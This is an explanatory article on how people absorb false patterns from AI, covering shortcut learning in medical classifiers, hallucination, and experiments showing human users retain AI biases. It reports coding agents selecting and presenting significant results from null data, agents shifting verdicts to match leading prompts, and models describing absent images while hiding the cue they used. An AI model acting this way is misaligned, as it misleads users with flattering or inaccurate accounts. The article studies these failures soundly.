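# Learning false patterns from AI: how misleading outputs affect what people know, and who is most at risk

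## What does it mean to learn something false from an AI system?

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read medical images, look up facts and explain unfamiliar subjects, and some of the output is wrong. Psychologists, medical researchers and computer scientists have begun to ask how these errors affect the people who see them, and in particular whether people keep false beliefs they picked up from a flawed system after they stop using it. The research borrows terms from several fields and uses them loosely, so it helps to define them with an example.

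Suppose a dermatology trainee is learning to tell harmless moles from melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs. For each photograph, an AI program displays a label and a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that counted most towards the label. When there is a ruler beside the mole, the program tends to label the photograph "melanoma" and highlight the ruler. The program is usually right. After a few weeks, the trainee has picked up the habit of worrying when she sees a ruler, though nobody taught her to. She then moves to a clinic where a nurse places a ruler beside every mole, so seeing one can't help her tell melanomas from harmless moles.

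The trainee is hypothetical, but real skin-cancer classifiers do have trouble with rulers. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) explain why in *CAMEO*, a method for making these classifiers depend less on image backgrounds. Clinicians tend to measure lesions that look suspicious, so rulers appear more often beside cancers. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a skin-lesion model in which the measuring scale counted slightly more towards "melanoma", while reddish skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "other".

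The link between rulers and melanoma is a spurious pattern, meaning a regularity in a dataset that does not reflect how the subject works and fails on new cases. The link holds in the trainee's photographs but not in the new clinic. Researchers call a spurious pattern a shortcut when a model has learned to use it for its predictions. Models learn shortcuts because training favours any cue that predicts the labels.

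The overlay is an explanation, meaning a reason given with an AI answer. Explanations can also be sentences, lists of features or similar past cases. This one is a heat map, or saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction. As Attia and Mukherjee point out, such a map comes from the model, so it shows which parts of the image influenced the model, and these may be parts a clinician would ignore. The glow on the ruler is therefore accurate about the program but misleading about moles. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, warns that the reason an opaque system generates for its answer may not match the computation behind that answer. Such a reason could be good dermatology and still be false about the program. An explanation can thus be wrong about the program or about the dermatology, but what the trainee learns about moles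 depends on whether the dermatology is right.

If someone asks a chatbot about moles on the feet, it might falsely reply that melanoma never occurs on the sole and cite a guideline that doesn't exist. This is a hallucination, a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in its sources. Hallucinations occur because language models generate likely text, which can be false.

Domain knowledge is a person's grasp of the facts of a subject and ability to do its tasks. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) borrows the distinction between "know-what" and "know-how" from behavioural science. Know-what is factual knowledge. The trainee has it if she can recite the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use for melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving). Know-how is procedural knowledge, the ability to carry out the task, and it can be measured by how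 well she sorts photographs on her own. She can have one without the other. For example, she might recite ABCDE flawlessly but still go by the rulers when she sorts the photographs, and she could cite the D for diameter as a plausible reason.

### Following, failing to learn, and learning something false

In one photograph from her first week, the mole is harmless, but the program says melanoma and she clicks "melanoma". This is overreliance, which means following AI output when it is wrong. If she noticed the smooth border and even colour but clicked "melanoma" anyway, the likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own contrary evidence. Greengrass splits automation bias into errors of commission, like hers, where bad advice replaces a correct judgment, and errors of omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared. We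 can't infer much from either error about what she will believe tomorrow, because she may just have been in a hurry.

Many studies measure only whether people follow an AI's advice, because that is easy to measure. One way is to ask for an answer, show the AI's answer and offer a chance to switch. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and they switched on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) instead compared groups with and without AI advice. In Experiment 1, 169 psychology students classified 60 pictures of fictitious tissue samples by which colour of cell was more common. About half the students saw recommendations from a fictitious AI, which was wrong on ten of the pictures,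 all of the same type. Those students misclassified 2.21 of the ten on average, compared with 0.69 for students working alone. Because the experiment ended with the advice still on the screen, it could show that students followed wrong advice but not whether they learned anything from it, so Vicente and Matute ran two more experiments.

The trainee might also learn nothing from her weeks with the program. She might click what it suggests, which is mostly right, and never work out how a melanoma differs from a harmless mole. Greengrass calls this never-skilling and distinguishes it from deskilling, in which a clinician loses an ability they already had. Both are hard to spot while the program is in use, because the results look fine. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of novices who learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans, points out that a tool can raise accuracy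 without any learning. It cites an experiment in which students who had used a version of GPT that gave complete solutions did worse at mathematics once they lost access to it. Never-skilling is harmful, but it leaves the trainee with a gap in her knowledge, which she may well be aware of, rather than a false belief about moles.

A trainee who worries when she sees a ruler is different, because she has learned a false rule and will apply it to patients the program never assesses. Greengrass calls this mis-skilling, where erroneous or biased output becomes part of a clinician's later reasoning. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on the training of dentists, uses the word for flawed reasoning that people acquire by accepting incorrect output uncritically. Only mis-skilling is flawed domain knowledge in the strict sense. Its visible sign is carry-over, meaning that a person repeats the AI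 system's error when they no longer have the system.

Repeatedly following wrong advice can teach someone a false rule, but people can also learn one without following any wrong advice. In the ruler case, the program was right on most of the photographs with rulers, so the trainee could have learned her rule entirely from correct answers. She would then get a perfect score in a study that counted only how often people accept wrong advice.

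### How an experiment catches a false rule

In the standard design, everyone first takes a pre-test alone. Some people then get AI help in a middle phase, and afterwards everyone takes a post-test on new cases without help. Spitzer and colleagues asked people to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture apart in photographs of buildings. They used six photographs for the pre-test, twelve for the middle phase and six for the post-test.

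The pre-test is needed because people's judgments differ from the start, and it needs to be long enough for those judgments to stabilize. In the study of sad and happy faces, participants began with a slight bias and lost it over 150 practice trials, before they had any contact with an AI. A researcher who sampled only the first trials would have mistaken this temporary bias for how participants normally judge faces.

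The choice of post-test cases matters even more. Suppose the trainee judges 20 photographs by the ruler alone. Ten show melanomas, and a ruler appears in eight of those and in two of the ten photographs of harmless moles. She gets 16 right and seems to have learned well. If the rulers are instead split evenly, five among the melanomas and five among the harmless moles, she gets 10 right, which is what a colleague who had learned nothing would average by guessing. A false rule can therefore look like skill on a post-test drawn from the same archive as the training pictures, and like ignorance in the total score on a fairer test. Her errors distinguish her from the guessing colleague, because they fall on every harmless mole with a ruler and every melanoma without one.

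Vicente and Matute built their Experiment 2 on this logic. The AI was wrong only on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. After 60 samples the advice stopped, and everyone sorted 25 more alone. People who had worked with the AI misclassified 18% of the 40/60 samples, against 5% for people who had never had it. On the mirror-image samples, 60% dark and 40% light, the error rates were 2% and 3%. The post-test also contained a few samples split 50/50, which have no right answer and which the AI had never labelled. People with no rule should sort these roughly at random, so a lean toward the label the AI wrongly gave the 40/60 samples is a sign that its error has spread to new cases.

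Vicente and Matute leave open whether people needed time to return to careful looking after a spell of ready-made answers or had learned a new criterion from the AI. The same people got nearly all of the mirror-image samples right, though these were about as hard, so general carelessness is a poor explanation. But the design can't rule out a habit that would have worn off by the next day. The post-test started straight after the AI phase, when such a habit and a lasting rule would produce the same results.

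In some experiments, people also report how sure they are, so researchers can score calibration, the match between how sure a person is and how often that person is right. He et al. compute it as −|K − p|, where p is the share of cases a person gets right and K is the person's average confidence, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing between two answers) to 1 (certainty). A perfect score is 0, and a trainee who is 90% sure on average but right 65% of the time scores −0.25. Because the formula uses averages, it can miss a false rule that someone has learned. If a trainee is certain about the quarter of cases she gets wrong and two-thirds sure about the rest, K and p are both 0.75 and her score is perfect.

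### Compared with whom?

Whether an AI system has harmed people's knowledge depends on whom they are compared with, and the building experiment shows how much the answer can change. Spitzer and colleagues put 40 people in each of four groups. The AI's label was always correct, and only the explanation varied. Incorrect explanations described features of the wrong style.

| Help in the middle phase | Correct on the post-test | Change from the pre-test |
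|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.25% | −2.9 points |
| Label only | 65.42% | +13.8 points |
| Label and correct explanation | 72.50% | +13.7 points |
| Label and incorrect explanation | 63.33% | +11.2 points |

Whether the incorrect explanations did harm depends on the comparison group. People who read them did 12 points better than people who had no AI, so using the system was better than going without it, despite its flaws. But they did 9 points worse than people who read correct explanations, a difference that measures the effect of the errors. Comparing them with people who saw only labels shows whether a bad explanation is worse than none, and that gap was about 2 points.

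These differences are uncertain. The 9-point gap was not statistically significant (p = .085), and much of it existed before anyone saw the AI, because the people who later got correct explanations happened to score higher on the pre-test. Measured as improvement, the gap shrinks to 2.5 points. The planned test of the 12-point advantage over no AI could detect only harm, not a benefit, but a regression that adjusted for workload, trust and experience with AI did find a benefit (p = .025).

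When people lose access to an AI, their scores can fall simply because they can no longer copy correct labels from the screen. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, the incorrect-explanation group fell from 86% to 63%, which they read as a sign that bad explanations hinder retention. But the correct-explanation group also fell by 20 points, so the drop alone doesn't support that conclusion. A study by He and colleagues separates performance with the AI from knowledge. It measures performance, the "tool effect," by comparing people who have the AI during the task with people who don't. It measures knowledge, the "trainer effect," by comparing people who all work alone, some of whom had the AI during training.

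The same problem comes up with remedies. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that people who read a warning took on less of an AI's bias than people who used the same AI without a warning. But when they added a group that had no AI, the warned participants still made more errors than that group.

The results also depend on what people without AI already know. In the tissue-sample task, the instructions stated the correct rule, everyone practised it, and people working alone made very few mistakes, so the AI could do a lot of harm but almost no good. In the building task, people started at between 52% and 59%, where guessing gives 33%, and those without AI did not improve. An adviser that always gave the right label could help them a lot, even if the label came with nonsense. Experiments like the first are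 almost bound to lean towards finding harm, and experiments like the second towards finding benefit. Neither makes the comparison the trainee's teachers would want, between the program and what she would otherwise have used, such as a textbook or a senior colleague who could have told her to ignore the ruler.

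## Where do misleading patterns and made-up statements come from?

The trainee's program could learn to treat rulers as a sign of melanoma even if its code had no bugs. Developers train a classifier by running labelled photographs through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels more often. This procedure doesn't check why a photograph has its label, so the classifier can learn to rely on rulers, just as it does on irregular borders, if they help it match the labels.

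Software that searches a dataset for relationships will find some that exist only by chance. A language model that lacks a fact will often generate a plausible statement in its place.

### What image models pick up

Chest drains are an example of a shortcut. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that detects drains will label many X-rays correctly, but those patients' doctors already know what is wrong. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that models performed worse on two public collections of chest X-rays when the researchers left out the images with drains.

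Most models use a mix of good and bad cues. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers, two of them consumer smartphone apps (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*). For each classifier, they trained a second model to redraw a photograph in two versions, changing only what made the classifier label one benign and the other malignant. Two dermatologists, who didn't know which version was which, noted the differences across thousands of these images.

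Much of what DeGrave and colleagues found made medical sense. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it nearly always made a melanoma classification more likely. But the surrounding skin also affected the results. One app, Scanoma, classified a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves. A pink tint across the whole picture affected most of the classifiers, which the team confirmed by shifting the colours of 20,260 images and running the classifiers again. Pinker images made a benign classification more likely with a classifier called DeepDerm and a malignant one more likely with Scanoma. No fact about melanoma could justify both responses, and the team suspects that they come from differences in how people took or processed the training photographs.

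Hair on the surrounding skin is a harder cue to judge. It often pushed verdicts towards benign, and it may be a clue to where on the body a lesion is, which could be relevant to the diagnosis. Deciding whether such a cue is spurious takes knowledge of dermatology that a learner doesn't yet have.

Many newer models take text along with the image, which gives them more shortcuts to learn. *UniMod* (2026) gives the example of a model that detects glaucoma, an eye disease, from a photograph of the retina and the doctor's notes. If the notes contain the words "suspected glaucoma", the model can do well without using the photograph.

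Models also use shortcuts on medical exam questions. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested openly available models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. Average accuracy was 63% with the image and 54% without it. A patient's history can legitimately point to the diagnosis, so these results alone don't prove that the models used shortcuts. Better evidence comes from 306 questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When the researchers edited the options to remove this cue without changing the medical content, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points.

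In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark (a standard test for AI models). On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading image models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since it couldn't process the images, it could only have been using patterns in the text. A student could watch it answer many questions correctly without learning anything about X-rays.

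### Would an explanation give the shortcut away?

A heat map might solve the problem by highlighting the ruler, so that the trainee could discount the answer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by deliberately building shortcuts into models. For instance, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a model to estimate bone age. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the class paired with that cue more than 85% of the time.

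The heat maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and chose images that contained it. Maps of images without the tag gave no reliable sign of the problem. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the maps worked poorly even though the researchers knew what to look for. The maps also sometimes highlighted the tag for models that didn't use it. So a heat map can't prove that a program relies on a shortcut, such as a ruler in the image, or rule it out. Heat maps are also poor at showing features that cover the whole image, such as a pink tint.

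Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants got a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
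|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps and concept scores lowered people's opinion of the shortcut model, but without a warning the median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the model. Concept scores measure how much a particular feature, such as a striped pattern, matters to a prediction, so someone has to think of the feature before it can be scored.

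*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and was less negative, concluding that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But it scored the explanation methods themselves, and a person may not notice a signal that a calculation can detect. Participants in the dog-breed study were asked to judge the model, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a trainee using a heat map to learn what melanoma looks like.

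### Search enough relations and some will look real

A classifier's shortcut usually reflects a real regularity in its training data, but an automated search can report relations that are just noise.

To test whether two things are related, an analyst typically computes a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no relation. By convention, a p-value of 5% or less counts as significant. This works reasonably well for a single question. But suppose a tool tests 100 relations, of which 10 are real, and detects a real relation 80% of the time (its statistical power). On average, it will find 8 of the 10 real relations, and 5% of the other 90, or 4.5, will appear significant by chance. So 4.5 of its 12.5 findings, or 36%, will be false.

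With a 5% threshold, the share of findings that are false depends heavily on how many of the relations were real, though people often assume it is 5%. The share would be about 6% if 50 of the 100 were real, and 86% if only one was.

A stricter threshold reduces false findings, but it also makes the tool miss more real relations. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.05% here. The tool would then report a false finding in about one search out of 22. But the power of a standard test on the same data would drop from 80% to about 25%, so the tool would miss seven or eight of the ten real relations. Someone who sees only the findings can't make this correction, because they don't know how many tests the tool ran.

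In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code a dataset about the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). This may be true, but even ten variables make 45 pairs, and if no two variables were related, the lowest p-value would still be 0.019 or less about 58% of the time, treating the tests as independent.

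People make the same mistake without AI. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), participants explored charts of synthetic data and reported their insights. The researchers knew which relations were real, and over 60% of the insights were false. Looking at a chart is an informal test, and people don't keep count of the charts that showed them nothing interesting. *Odds and insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) found, in an experiment with paid participants, that showing uncertainty in charts could reduce false discoveries.

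When an AI agent analyses data, the person using it may never see the analyses that found nothing. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They gave the data to agents and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". The agents could choose among nine outcomes at two points in time, which participants to include and what to adjust for. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets. GPT-6.1-Sol did so in 88% of datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. A single test chosen in advance would have given a significant result in about 5%. Because the simulated data might have made false findings unusually likely, the researchers also took real data from three published studies and scrambled the treatment or made one up. GPT-6-Luna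 still reported a significant result 97% of the time.

The individual analyses were sound. When the researchers ran the agents' own programs on fresh data with no effects, 4 to 6% of the results were significant, as expected by chance. The problem was that the agents had picked which analysis to report after seeing the results, so a student who checked the code line by line would find no mistake in it.

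Because an agent is a program, researchers can rerun it to measure this selection. Gunsilius and colleagues restarted their agent on random parts of the data and counted how often it chose the same analysis again. On a well-known dataset about minimum wages and restaurant jobs, the agent chose it again in 12.6% of the reruns where that analysis looked at least as significant as it originally had, and in 7.2% of the others. Correcting for this difference raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the trials with no effects, the corrected test gave false findings about 5% of the time. But when the programme had a modest real effect, the corrected test found it half the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

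The user's request strongly affects whether an AI's findings are misleading. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with its strongest result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gave two agents a specific hypothesis about immigration and support for social policy, and they reached conclusions broadly consistent with those of human research teams. But leading wording can bias an agent's conclusions even when it has a specific hypothesis to test. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*, reports that a prompt favouring the hypothesis raised the share of an agent's verdicts supporting it from 10% to 90%, although the statistical analysis stayed the same. A novice who doesn't yet know what to test is likely to make the riskiest kind of request, an open-ended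 one for something interesting.

### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Made-up statements come partly from pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of text which words are likely to follow others. Spelling follows patterns that appear everywhere, so models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, and while Einstein's appears often enough for a model to learn it, another person's might appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. The model still learns that a date comes after the words "was born on", so it produces one even when it hasn't learned the right date.

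Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks: generating true statements, and sorting a mix of half true statements and half random errors into true and false. They prove that a model's error rate in generating is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus two correction terms. These terms are small if wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which pretraining encourages. For a birthday the model has never seen, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. The model can only guess when sorting these, so it gets half of them wrong. Twice that error rate is 100%, and the corrections are small, so nearly every such birthday it generates will be false.

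"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also estimates how common these errors should be, using an idea of Alan Turing's. If many facts appear exactly once in a body of text, many others probably don't appear at all. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true.

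Better models can avoid some other errors. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells out the word and correctly counts one. Reasoning does not help, however, when the model needs a fact that was never in its training text, such as a person's birthday.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Developers train models further after pretraining, but they compare the results on benchmarks that may not reward that answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

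OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how scoring by accuracy alone can favour the worse model. On a test of factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini scores higher, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

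Kalai and colleagues propose penalties of this kind. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is exactly 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points and gains nothing by guessing. Their case against current grading is an argument about incentives, supported by the survey of benchmarks. An experiment that trained the same model under both kinds of scoring would strengthen it.

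Human preferences probably add to the problem. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model can then get more reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be much use as a chatbot. The practical issue is how often a model should decline to answer. There is some evidence that models could judge this sensibly,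 since larger ones have reasonably calibrated internal signals of their uncertainty. Looking facts up also helps, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report that hallucination persists even in state-of-the-art models.

Hallucinations can be less consistent than shortcuts. A person who asks a chatbot the same question several times may get different answers, as with Kalai's three birthdays, and become suspicious. A classifier that relies on rulers in photographs will make the same mistake on every similar photograph, and a consistent mistake is easier to learn as a rule.

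### Why a wrong answer can come with a good explanation

A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, by predicting likely text. After a wrong answer, the likely next text is an argument for that answer. The training data contain many well-written medical arguments, so the explanation can have the right vocabulary and structure even when the diagnosis is wrong.

Asadi and colleagues asked models about images but left the images out. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, without mentioning that there was no image. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent medical images, its answers leaned towards disease, and melanoma was a common diagnosis for skin. The written reasoning looked the same as reasoning about a real image. When a model had probably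 got the answer from a cue in the question, it often didn't mention the cue and instead described an image that would have justified the answer.

The same thing can happen when the image is there. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) introduces a measure of how often medical models make claims about what an image shows when their answers don't depend on it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can detect this from a single output. Its test compares a model's responses with and without the image, but someone reading one answer and its explanation sees only one of those responses.

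## Do people keep an AI system's errors after the system is taken away?

Experiments since 2023 show that some people learn an AI system's consistent mistakes and repeat them after the system is taken away. The evidence so far covers minutes rather than weeks and comes from tasks that people do only in a laboratory.

### One systematic error

The most direct evidence comes from Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample task. In Experiment 2 (199 participants), the AI was always wrong on samples with 40% dark cells. While its advice was on the screen, people misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the advice stopped, the AI-assisted group's error rate was still 13 percentage points higher, down from 29.

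The AI's mistake was easy to learn because it fitted a simple rule. Half the participants learned that a mostly dark sample meant disease, and the other half learned the reverse. For the first group, the AI called every sample with 40% or more dark cells diseased and every sample with 30% or fewer healthy. Its labels were consistent, but the cut-off was too low. Someone who had learned that cut-off would also call an evenly split sample diseased. In the unaided phase, people who had used the AI gave the answer that matched its cut-off on an average of 2.91 of the five evenly split samples, compared with 2.15 for people who hadn't used it. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = .011).

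Experiment 3 gives stronger evidence that people learned something. Its 197 participants sorted 40 samples with the AI and 40 without, and half of them started with the AI. That half misclassified 37% of the critical samples with the AI's help and 33% afterwards, which was not a significant drop. Their errors also didn't fade significantly over the 40 unaided samples. Vicente and Matute point out that the errors should have gradually disappeared if people had only needed time to get back into the habit of looking carefully. The group that started with the AI also gave the AI's label to an average of 3.72 of the five evenly split samples, compared with 2.65 for people who had not yet used the AI.

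Practicing without the AI first didn't protect people from its errors, though Vicente and Matute had expected it to. People who got the AI second misclassified 7% of the critical samples on their own and 37% once the AI started advising them. Noticing the AI's mistakes wasn't much protection either, since about 81% of participants in Experiment 3 said they had noticed some.

People varied widely around these averages. In Experiment 3, individual error rates after the AI was removed had a mean of 33% and a standard deviation of 38 points. With only ten critical samples per person, some of that spread is chance, but most of it isn't. Some people probably adopted the AI's rule almost completely, while many others hardly adopted it at all.

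The same researchers have replicated the effect. Vicente and Matute designed their 2026 experiments to test warnings, but the groups that got no warning serve as replications. In two of the three new experiments, the AI was wrong on samples with 60% dark cells instead of 40%, so the effect doesn't depend on one kind of picture. The table gives the share of critical samples that people misclassified.

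| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI | Without any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Experiment 2 | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, Experiment 3 | 37% | 33% | 7% (before using it) |
| 2026, Experiment 1 | 29% | 19% | no such group |
| 2026, Experiment 2 | about 30% | about 28% | no such group |
| 2026, Experiment 3 | 35% | 24% | 6% |

How much of the error people keep varies a lot, even when the task is nearly the same. In some experiments people dropped half of the error when the AI was taken away, and in others they dropped almost none. The experiments' designs don't clearly explain the difference. In Experiment 3 of 2023, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the samples, compared with a sixth in Experiment 2. People still kept most of the error, although one might have expected them to learn less from a less reliable AI.

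### A small bias that comes back larger

All of those results come from one laboratory and one task. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found related effects with different tasks in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. They followed a bias from one group of people into an AI model and then into another group of people.

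In the first group, 50 people each judged whether 100 sets of faces were more sad or more happy, seeing each set for half a second. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new sets, half of them sad, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. When they trained the same type of network on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the first network's bias came from people's answers.

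A model can end up with a bigger bias than its training data if the data are noisy, as people's answers were here. They were right only 63% of the time, so the network often had little basis for predicting them from the faces. When a network can't predict the answer from the picture, it will match the most answers by giving the more common one every time. Suppose the answers are random except that 53% are "sad". A network that always answers "sad" will match 53% of them. One that answers "sad" 53% of the time and "happy" 47% of the time will match only 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on answers like these, and it called every set sad.

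Finally, 50 new people, whose initial bias had disappeared with practice, did 300 trials with the network's help. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set of faces, so they can't have been copying it. Their final lean toward "more sad" was about 11 points, compared with 3 points in the first group.

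To find out whether AI was responsible, the researchers ran the same chain with people in place of the network. A second group, who studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces, said "more sad" about 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. A third group, who saw the second group's answers, didn't pick up a bias, averaging 51.5% compared with 50.6% during practice.

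The human partners were less biased than the network, and participants also knew they were human, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more groups with false labels. When they presented the network's answers as a person's, participants drifted from 50.5% to 55.3%. When they presented human answers as an AI's, participants drifted from 49.0% to 54.6%. So the strength of the bias and the belief that it came from an AI both contributed. A human colleague as biased as the network would probably also have passed on some of the bias, but less than the network did.

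The same process can also make people more accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going to the right. They worked with three simple programs in turn. One always gave the correct percentage, one was about 25 points too high on average, and one was wrong at random. People again gave their own estimate before they saw the program's. With the biased program, their estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, a bigger improvement than with either of the others. The effects were larger in new groups that each used only one program for five blocks. The biased program shifted estimates by about 5 points, and the accurate one cut the average error by about 3.6 points.

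Even the larger shift was only a fifth of the program's own bias, so people were far from fully adopting its judgments. They also thought the accurate program had influenced them most, although the biased one had influenced them just as much.

In the face and dot experiments, people were still using the AI when the researchers measured the drift, so the results are evidence that people learn a bias but only weak evidence that they keep it. The same limit applies to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), in which people used an AI to help estimate how likely patients were to have dengue or influenza. When the AI's training data over-represented one disease, the dengue estimates people made before seeing the AI's advice rose from trial to trial. When the training data was balanced, these estimates fell.

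Glickman and Sharot did test people after exposure in one experiment, with 100 participants. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead of the pictures, the figure went from 28% to 27%. The effect carried over from a widely used AI system, and participants only had to look at its pictures for a second and a half at a time. But the question has no strictly correct answer, so the change is less clearly a gain in false knowledge than the one with the tissue samples.

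### True examples, false categories

An AI system that chooses what people see can also mislead them without giving a wrong answer. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025), in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, tested this with a program modelled on a video site's recommendation system. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports that the researchers recruited 343 people and analysed data from 200.

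Participants learned to sort imaginary aliens into eight categories. Each alien had six features, such as brightness and curvature, hidden behind grey boxes that participants could click to open. A control group saw a random mix of aliens and opened every box. A second group, the active learners, chose which categories to study. A program chose the aliens for three other groups.

For each feature, the program kept a score estimating how likely the person was to open its box. Every score started at 50%. If someone opened the brightness box on seven of the first eight trials, the brightness score became (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 80%. Using data from the active learners, the program then predicted which of 32 possible aliens would get this person to open the most boxes. It picked one of the top twelve at random, favouring those with higher predictions. In one of the three groups, it also uncovered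 the features in order of their scores, highest first.

Everything people saw was true, but the selection was narrow. In the two sets of categories where the experiment worked best, 109 of the 120 people in the personalised groups missed at least one of the eight categories throughout all 128 learning trials. They also opened fewer boxes and, when they later sorted new aliens, made more errors than the control group. According to Dolan, they were often highly confident in their wrong answers, especially about aliens from categories they had rarely or never seen. They could choose a category they hadn't met, but they tended to apply what they already knew.

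True examples can teach a false category. If the dermatology trainee learns from correctly labelled photographs that happen to leave out melanomas without dark pigment, she will conclude that melanomas are dark. When she sees a pink one, she will be confident that it is harmless because it lacks what she thinks is the main sign of melanoma, and she won't notice that it is unfamiliar. If the photographs instead differ mainly in colour, she could stop checking borders, and two kinds of lesion that differ only in their borders would then look the same to her.

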